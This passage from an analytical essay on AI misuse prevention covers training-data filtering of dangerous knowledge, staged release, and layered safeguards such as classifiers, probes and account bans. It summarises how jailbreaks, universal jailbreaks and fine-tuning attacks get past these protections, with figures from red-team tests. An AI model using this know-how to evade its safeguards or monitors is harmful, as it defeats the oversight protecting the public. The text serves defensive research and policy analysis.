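The second premise depends on what counts as a hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and quotes her definition of a hazard as a state or set of conditions of a system that will lead to an accident under some set of worst-case surroundings. Dobbe recommends drawing the system's boundary to include the conditions designers can partly control. For a hosted model, those conditions include who can log in and what happens to their requests. The hazard is then that an attacker has working access to the model's hacking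 skills, and the company can remove it either by leaving out the skills or by keeping the attacker from using them. Only the first option exists for an open-weight model, so the second premise is much more plausible for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

The third premise runs into the problem of dual use. A printer who replaces a hazardous solvent with plant-based ink can still print, because his customers were never paying for the solvent's dangerous property. But a security firm that wants to find the holes in a client's network is paying for the same skill an attacker would use, so removing the hazard also removes the product.

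Adler and Klaes describe a similar case in engineering, a robot with a gripper that works beside people. Permanently limiting the gripper's speed and force makes it safer but less effective. They write that inherently safe design very often limits the usefulness of autonomous systems too much. Their alternative is to slow the gripper only when a person is near, much as a filter blocks only some requests.

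That alternative works only as well as it recognises the situation. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Content filters are often classifiers of this kind. At the strictest level of the safety standard they discuss, a protective function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The classifier error rates are four years old and come from ordinary errors rather than attacks, so they do not give the failure rate of a current filter. But they illustrate why engineers who accept that removal would give up too much may still be uneasy about the alternative.

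### Building only systems with a limited purpose

One way to defend the third premise is to question whether developers need such general systems. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres do this in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article mostly about the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any intellectual task. In an engineering argument separate from that history, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it is for and under what conditions it will run, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system whose purpose is undefined. They therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety procedures can be developed.

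Dobbe raises a similar worry, based on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits like those the strength of steel places on a bridge builder, so people keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson traces nearly all serious software-related accidents over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe therefore calls large language models unsafe by design.

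One objection to building narrow systems is that users want general ones. The same person may want a chatbot to check a contract and plan a child's birthday party, without buying two products. Developers also prefer to train one model rather than hundreds, and many narrow tasks need broad knowledge. A tool for summarising medical records, for example, has to understand ordinary language, abbreviations and some biology.

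This reply is strong against building only narrow systems, but weaker against leaving particular capabilities out of a general one. Most people who want one assistant for contracts and birthday parties would never notice that it could not write exploits. The popularity of general models is evidence that users value breadth, but not that they value every capability those models have.

A limited purpose also does not prevent misuse by itself. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that they had changed software for designing medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. Someone would still have had to make them, but the software contained dangerous knowledge despite its narrow scope.

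A limited purpose does make misuse easier to block. A service that only translates restaurant menus can reject a request for malware without working out who is asking or why, whereas a general assistant has to judge the request. Gebru and Torres's proposal is thus partly an argument for better containment through an early decision about scope.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known reason for waiting is that people are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car,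 which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is an argument for acting early, although people often cite the dilemma in favour of acting late. Collingridge concluded that people should choose technologies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong. For AI, this favours offering a model through an API over publishing its weights, and a capability that engineers can switch off separately over one spread through the entire model.

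The first half applies to only some aspects of misuse. The commission could hardly have predicted suburbs, but a developer does not need to watch a new technology for ten years to know that criminals want malware or that nerve agents kill people. The uncertainty is usually about how much a particular model would help, and whether criminals would bother to use it. There is less reason to wait when a new tool could contribute to a harm that is already well known.

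An argument for early regulation faces the other side of the dilemma. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment. Users got around ChatGPT's protections within a day of its launch, despite extensive testing, and the Centre estimates that training away a model's protections can cost as little as $200. The paper calls on policymakers to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require guarantees before development begins.

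However, if experts cannot find a finished model's dangerous abilities, someone who has only a plan for the model will know even less about them. The Centre for Future Generations can avoid this objection by ruling out whole categories of systems, and it mentions a proposal to regulate agents that plan over the long term. Such a rule doesn't require predicting what a particular model will be able to do, but it is blunt, like other early measures. The ChatGPT example is also about people getting around a safeguard, so it supports acting early only if the developer could have left out the capability that the safeguard restricted.

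### Learning from gradual release

Developers often respond to Collingridge's dilemma by proposing to learn in small steps. They release a model to some people or with some limits, see what happens, and adjust before the next step. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that putting a succession of increasingly capable systems into real use would teach it more than a single large release and would give society time to prepare.

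OpenAI's early language models offer some evidence that misuse is hard to predict before release. In 2019 OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so it released progressively larger versions over nine months. When it published the largest in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It offered GPT-3, the successor, through an API, which let it monitor how customers used the model. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* in 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation it had focused on. Some were promoting dubious medical products and others were acting out racist fantasies, uses that developers would probably not have ranked high among the risks when planning a release.

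System safety also supports paying attention to a system after launch. Dobbe cites Jens Rasmussen's finding that protections tend to decay in operation, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Even a well-designed system therefore needs audits, incident investigations, and ways for people to report problems.

But the method works only when people can survive their mistakes and learn from them in time. In aviation, where Leveson calls it "fly-fix-fly," investigators find out why a plane crashed and engineers prevent another crash from the same cause. This works well for airliners because their designs change slowly, so lessons from one plane still apply to the next. When manufacturers introduced new technology such as electronic flight controls, accident rates on those aircraft rose, and pilots began making different kinds of mistakes. Military planners eventually judged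 the method too costly for their most complex systems and unacceptable for nuclear weapons. AI models change much faster than airliners, and the worst cases of misuse seem closer to nuclear weapons accidents than to plane crashes.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn about by waiting. Suppose severe misuse of a model happens at a constant average rate, and two years pass without a case. By the usual 95% standard, that rules out only rates above about 1.5 cases a year, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of no cases in two years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out rates above one case a decade would take about thirty years without a case. Two years is long enough to learn about spam, which produces thousands of examples a month, but too short to learn much about an attack that might happen once a decade and kill a great many people.

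The other condition is that the company can withdraw the capability. An invented example shows how much this matters. A capability is worth 10 units a year to legitimate users for ten years. There is an 80% chance that nobody misuses it seriously and a 20% chance that misuse does 100 units of harm each year. One year of use reveals which case is true.

| Choice | First year | Next nine years | Total |
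|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host it, and withdraw it if misuse appears | 10 − 20 = −10 | 80% × 90 = 72 | 62 |
| Publish the weights | 10 − 20 = −10 | 9 × (−10) = −90 | −100 |

On average, the capability does more harm than good in any given year, yet building and hosting it is better than not building it, because the company can keep it if it proves harmless and withdraw it if it does not. If the company publishes the weights, it learns the same thing but cannot withdraw the capability. GPT-2's staged release had this weakness, because OpenAI could pause before releasing the next version but could not recall the versions that people had already downloaded.

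A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot reverse any deaths the model has already helped cause. If serious misuse would do 1,000 units of harm in the first year, the expected loss for that year is 190 units, and the total for hosting over the decade is −118. Irreversible harm is the strongest objection to learning by release, and better monitoring answers it only if it catches the attack before the harm occurs.

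### Whether a model can be safe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for acting late. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a persuasive email to a company's employees may come from a marketer or from someone planning to steal passwords, and the text can be identical in both cases. The dangerous part of a phishing message is often the link or attachment, which the model never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defenders to rely mainly on protections outside the model, such as email scanning and lists of malicious websites. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

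The tradition behind the case for early action agrees with much of this. Leveson argues that safety is a property of whole systems, and that calling a valve safe is meaningless without knowing what it is connected to. Dobbe gives an example from policing of a problem that adjusting the model alone cannot fix. Engineers can remove a statistical bias from a model that predicts crime, but if officers use it to send more patrols to neighbourhoods they already over-police, arrests there will still rise.

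Nobody can therefore certify a model as safe by examining it in isolation, but changing the model can still help prevent misuse. A chemical's danger depends on ventilation, training and the distance to the nearest town, but a plant that holds none of the chemical cannot leak it. Likewise, if a model cannot write a working exploit, its users cannot get one from it, whatever their intentions, though they might still get one by retraining the model or connecting it to other tools.

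Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on someone being able to use the context. With phishing, the email provider, the employer's security team and the bank can all do so. With other misuse, there may be nobody who can. If a man uses a downloaded model on his own computer to make sexual images of a child, there is no message to scan or link to block, and the images are harmful as soon as they exist, whatever their purpose.

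## Leaving a dangerous capability out during training

A developer who thinks a capability is too dangerous to build can still train the model and leave that capability out, usually by filtering out the pretraining data the model would learn it from. In the earlier example of a model with hacking skills, leaving those skills out gained slightly more than filtering requests did, but only if engineers could do so without damaging the model's other abilities. Experiments since 2025 suggest that engineers can come close to this for knowledge of dangerous biology, but there is much less evidence that they can for hacking.

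### How to filter a training set

The developer starts by defining what the model should not know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took their target from WMDP-Bio, an existing test whose multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions are harmless, but they are close to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability. They wanted a model that knew no medicine but was still good at biology.

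Next, the developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects. A simple text search then cleared about 92% of the training documents because they contained too few of those terms. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, could judge the rest by their meaning, so it would not remove a school textbook just for mentioning pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

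A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a bad filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic report by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), compared several ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions about what to flag was the most accurate method, but it was too expensive to use on the whole dataset. When the researchers added it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the AI-written documents they had used to test the classifiers.

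Removing flagged documents, such as virology papers, also leaves less science in the dataset, so the model might get worse at science in general. In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the text search had flagged and the classifier had then cleared. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about genetically modified crops has one sentence about hepatitis vaccines, their filter can take out the medical words and keep the rest. It either replaces those words with a placeholder or lets the model read them without learning to predict them.

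After training, the developer compares the model with an otherwise identical one that learned from unfiltered data. It checks that the filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge and has kept everything else, and both checks are easy to get wrong. Always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%, close to the roughly 50% that O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had reached when they stopped training it. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. To check for lost knowledge in other areas, they tested general knowledge with the biology questions taken out, and then school and college biology, where an overly broad filter would do the most harm.

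### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text each. For the most heavily filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the text search had flagged, 8.42% of those in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biothreat questions when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall measurably.

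The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful text. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods did about equally well. Circuit breaking did better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions but worse when the model judged each answer separately.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of texts. Earlier methods for protecting a finished model typically fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, the longest attack the researchers tried. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. A company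 that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove the protection that circuit breaking provides.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. The text may be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though they cover only harmless stand-ins. The tamper resistance of a filtered model therefore depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to find the material that the developer removed.

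A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped by impairing the models' ability to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

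It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. But they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the result does not show whether a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a workable plan. An untrained person would want that kind of help from an AI agent with web access.

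The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology to the training data, but this did not reliably help and often left the model with more of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove. The experiments were also limited because the models were much weaker than leading ones and had not been trained as chatbots, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

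### Larger models forget more, but relearn easily

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. This matters because filtering that worked only on small models would be of little use to the companies whose models cause the most concern. They measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token filtering, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered one. With document filtering, it would need about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They lost a little knowledge of biology but not of other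 sciences.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while larger models also learn the specifics of a subject, which they can't do if that subject has been filtered out of their training data.

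The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knows, not how hard it is to teach. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty by fine-tuning models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. It also tested a way of strengthening the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, the researchers trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that it got worse at medicine while it learned everything else. The numbers are millions of tokens of fine-tuning.

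| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel, were enough for the largest model. This study and *Deep Ignorance* used very different tests, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning many of the facts it would need to answer questions. Still, the result makes it hard to call filtering permanent. Suppression multiplied the fine-tuning required for the largest model by twenty, with hardly any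 loss of performance on general text but some extra damage on biology. Two million tokens is still not much for a determined attacker to collect on a subject with a large public literature.

Sorting mistakes also weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat harms the model's other abilities. Roland and colleagues tested a harder case, in which only half of the training data had labels and the filter treated everything unlabelled as safe. The filtered model had about as much knowledge of the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training.

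Modular training, the method Roland and colleagues proposed, lowered that figure to 60%. They think that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Modular training is also cheaper for a company that wants several versions of a model, because it takes only one training run. Filtering takes a separate run for each version, which would have meant five in their experiment.

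Nobody has published comparable experiments on models as large as the leading ones. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend eventually reverses, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. If so, results from models with a few billion parameters would overstate how well filtering works on larger ones.

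### Filtering in practice

Developers of biological models have already filtered their training data. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences, and their developers usually publish the weights, so people can run the models without anyone checking their requests. As Maiwald and colleagues describe, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins.

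Neither result shows how long the protection lasts. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made that comparison for protein models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data with different groups of viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

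In one test, the researchers had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation for models trained on unfiltered data rose by 0.196 between the smallest model and the largest (a perfect ranking would score 1). For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both kinds of model, so the filter limited improvement on viral proteins with almost no effect on the rest.

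The loss varied widely around this average from one virus family to another. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342 at the largest size. In the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018. On the simpler task of filling in hidden parts of a protein, the filtered models tended to lose most on the families that the unfiltered model had handled best. A filter can't remove much ability where the unfiltered model had little, and a developer worried about a particular pathogen would have to test the model on that pathogen.

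The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance recovered almost completely at every model size, and the largest model needed at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $80. The attackers in this experiment had an easier task than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public and no expert has to write them up. For models like these, removing the data from training achieves little unless somebody also controls access to it. Maiwald and colleagues see some support for controlling access in their results, because a model that had not been trained on a viral family did not learn about that family from the others.

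The model with 3 billion parameters needed three to six times as much computing to recover the capability as the one with 650 million, so the amount of computing required might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

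Companies that build general-purpose models have been less open. O'Brien and colleagues list several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that had by 2025 publicly mentioned filtering harmful content. None gave precise details about what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, makes the same complaint, citing the documentation for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS as an example.

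Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic is more informative. They trained pairs of medium-sized models, one with the filter and one without, and tested them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on standard tests of general knowledge, prose and code. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance. This is a useful improvement, but the filtered model kept two-thirds of the measurable knowledge. They left the effects of fine-tuning the model, and of giving it dangerous text, to future work.

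### Knowledge comes out more easily than skill

Nearly all of these experiments removed a subject from the training data. A company could use the same method against other kinds of misuse only if the capability involved comes from a recognisable set of documents.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping someone develop a weapon, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text, but they refer to only one study for each half of the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot learn them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text.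 Two other groups had found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to learn to recognise abuse to avoid it.

A later stage of training provides similar evidence. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment in which researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by how much each seemed to contribute to an unwanted behaviour. Removing the top tenth and retraining worked no better than removing a tenth at random. This is consistent with the biology results, because the researchers were trying to remove a habit rather than a body of facts.

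Hacking fits neither description well. It is complex, so Bengio and colleagues' comparison might suggest that filtering would work, but much of it does not depend on rare facts. Finding a flaw in a program means reading the code and noticing where it does something its author did not intend, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer could delete every article about breaking into computers and still teach the model most of this skill from ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues use coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness.

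Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity as one of four subjects, which shows that engineers can separate the literature on hacking from the rest but doesn't establish whether they can separate the skill. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, while the main part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They measured success by how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers with the module switched off, and a model can be bad at that and still be good at finding flaws in software. They warn that where a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, a clean separation may be impossible by any method.

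Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related gap in their work. Their classifier identifies text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove any text that makes the model more capable. These are nearly the same documents for medicine but may be very different for hacking, and nobody yet has an efficient way to find documents that teach a skill without mentioning it.

A company can therefore leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and still sell a good general assistant. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model by teaching the filtered one the removed material, instead of training from scratch. They think this would be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. They also found that their token-filtered model was easier to train to refuse medical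 questions, so filtering need not get in the way of later safeguards, and they recommend using both.

With hacking, the choice is closer to whether to build a model that programs well at all. A company can decline to add training in writing exploits, but if hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, leaving it out means leaving out much of the programming too. In the earlier calculation, leaving out the hacking skills prevented 20 units of harm and gave up legitimate uses worth only 1. If the company instead had to give up programming worth 40 units, it would lose 20 units more than it gained, and even a filter that stopped only half of the misuse would be better.

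## What safeguards on a deployed model can and cannot do

A company that keeps a dual-use skill in its model must rely on safeguards to limit misuse. The result of the earlier comparison between a filter and not building depended mostly on *m*, the share of harm that safeguards stop. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest the best safeguards have become much harder to get past, but only on some models and some subjects, and only while the developer hosts the model.

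### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a man trying to grow a dangerous pathogen asks a hosted AI assistant why his cultures keep dying.

The man first needs an account. The provider can check his email address, his payment card or, for a restricted service, his employer. This may take minutes, or days if someone has to phone a laboratory, but it does not slow down later requests. The check can wrongly reject legitimate people who have the wrong paperwork, such as a scientist at an institute the provider doesn't know. The man passes because he has a valid card and no history of abuse. The check happens before he asks his question, so it can't take the question into account.

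An input classifier, usually a smaller model than the one that answers, reads the user's question and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. It runs on every request, so it adds a little delay and computation to millions of harmless conversations. It also has to judge the question before there is an answer to check, which is difficult because vaccine researchers ask about dying cultures too. If the provider blocks every such question, it loses those researchers as users. Suppose the question looks routine and gets through.

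The model itself may still refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down requests like this one. Refusing takes no extra time, since the model has to reply anyway. The model can also give a partial answer that explains the general biology but leaves out the troubleshooting. But Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that this training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. And because the same model screens the man's request and writes the answer, a jailbreak that works on the model also gets him the answer.

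An output classifier is meant to catch harmful answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, even when the question seemed innocent. It checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. The service must either hold text back until the classifier has checked it or risk cutting answers off mid-sentence. Some answers look harmless without the question, so newer systems use an exchange classifier, which checks the question and answer together.

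If the answer gets through, the provider still has a record of it. Logging blocks nothing and causes no false alarms, but users lose some privacy. Clifford notes that a provider can limit this loss by compiling reports on general patterns of misuse without having staff read individual conversations. Software, and then perhaps an employee, can use the logs to review everything the man has asked over several weeks, which may be alarming even if no single conversation was. But this review can take hours or days, and by then he may have what he wanted.

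After the review, the provider can warn the user, reduce their access or ban them. A ban prevents future help but doesn't undo help already given. If the user tries to open another account, the provider has another chance to stop them at the account check, this time with a list of banned names and cards. A mistaken ban also harms a legitimate user much more than a mistaken refusal, because it takes away the whole service instead of one answer.

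Providers would often ban innocent users if they relied on classifiers alone. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, each from a different user, and 1,000 of them are seriously malicious. A classifier flags 0.05% of all requests and catches 95% of the malicious ones. Of the 50,000 requests flagged, 950 are malicious, so banning every flagged user would ban about fifty innocent users for every malicious one.

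### Why three layers can be little better than one

Developers call this combination of safeguards defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose a service has three layers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three. If they all fail on the same requests, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

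Real layers fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap can let many more harmful requests through. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% overall, three layers together miss about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if fully independent. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce the misses only to about 1.01%, whereas with full independence it would reduce them from 0.1% to 0.01%.

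These percentages describe requests picked at random, but an attacker keeps trying until something works. Even if the layers miss only 0.1% of his attempts and he learns nothing from his failures, he has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. He can then reuse what worked and share it with others. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get most harmful requests in a subject past the safeguards, however low the average miss rate is.

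The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues compares defence in depth to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. An attacker looks for a place where the holes line up, discarding every attempt that any layer stops and keeping those that get through them all. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows that safety work can reduce rule-breaking without stopping determined attackers. According to Clifford, OpenAI's safety work had cut the model's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but people jailbroke it within 24 hours of its release.

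Engineers can make this search harder by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic with two kinds of classifier. One was a separate language model that read the conversation, and the other was a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. The scores of two separate language models matched each other more closely than the probe's scores matched either of theirs. Pairing the probe with one language model stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, even though the second pair needed more compute. The researchers chose the weighting for each pair on the same data they tested it on, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. For the best pair, however, averaging the two scores did almost as well.

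Suspending accounts also limits how many attempts an attacker can make. If a provider suspends an account after 20 flagged requests, someone who needs 1,000 attempts needs 50 accounts, and even a modest check on new accounts becomes a nuisance. Suspensions don't stop someone who starts with a jailbreak that somebody else found.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. For a company with millions of users, that much extra computing is a large expense for stopping a small number of people.

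Cunningham and colleagues compared their own version of that design with three successors. They paid outside testers to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious failure when a single attack produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious failures | Testers' queries | Failures per million queries | Users' queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
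|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in compute. The probe reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it can check every conversation with almost no extra compute and send only about 5.5% of them to the classifier that needs more. The newest system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers. If the older system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the newest would add less than 1%.

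The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests, because the last row depends on a single failure. If the newest system failed as often as the first, testers sending 198,000 queries would have found about 3.7 failures on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system is therefore probably harder to defeat than the first, but the difference could be due to chance. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions. The paid testers found no such attack against the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

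Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two systems in between refused fewer than the newest one. All these rates include correct refusals, so at most one query in 2,000 was a legitimate one that the newest system would have blocked.

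The best version of the probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed in a collection of about 7,000 recorded exchanges. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the classifier, so an attacker with time to experiment would probably succeed more often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much effort a skilled person needs to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the improved safeguards made jailbreaks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

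Defeating the safeguards does not always give an attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. AISI, by contrast, reports that the forbidden information its jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. Most likely, some attacks make the answers less accurate and others don't, and an attacker who can recognise a bad answer will keep looking for a better attack. A novice may not recognise a bad answer. AISI warns that a model can comply without giving accurate help that a beginner can use.

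The hours of expert work needed to break a safeguard may also become a poor measure of protection. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces an expert's time with computing, which tends to get cheaper.

Protection also varies widely from one company to another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They tried 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques, then 500 combinations chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects (hacking and four kinds of weapons).

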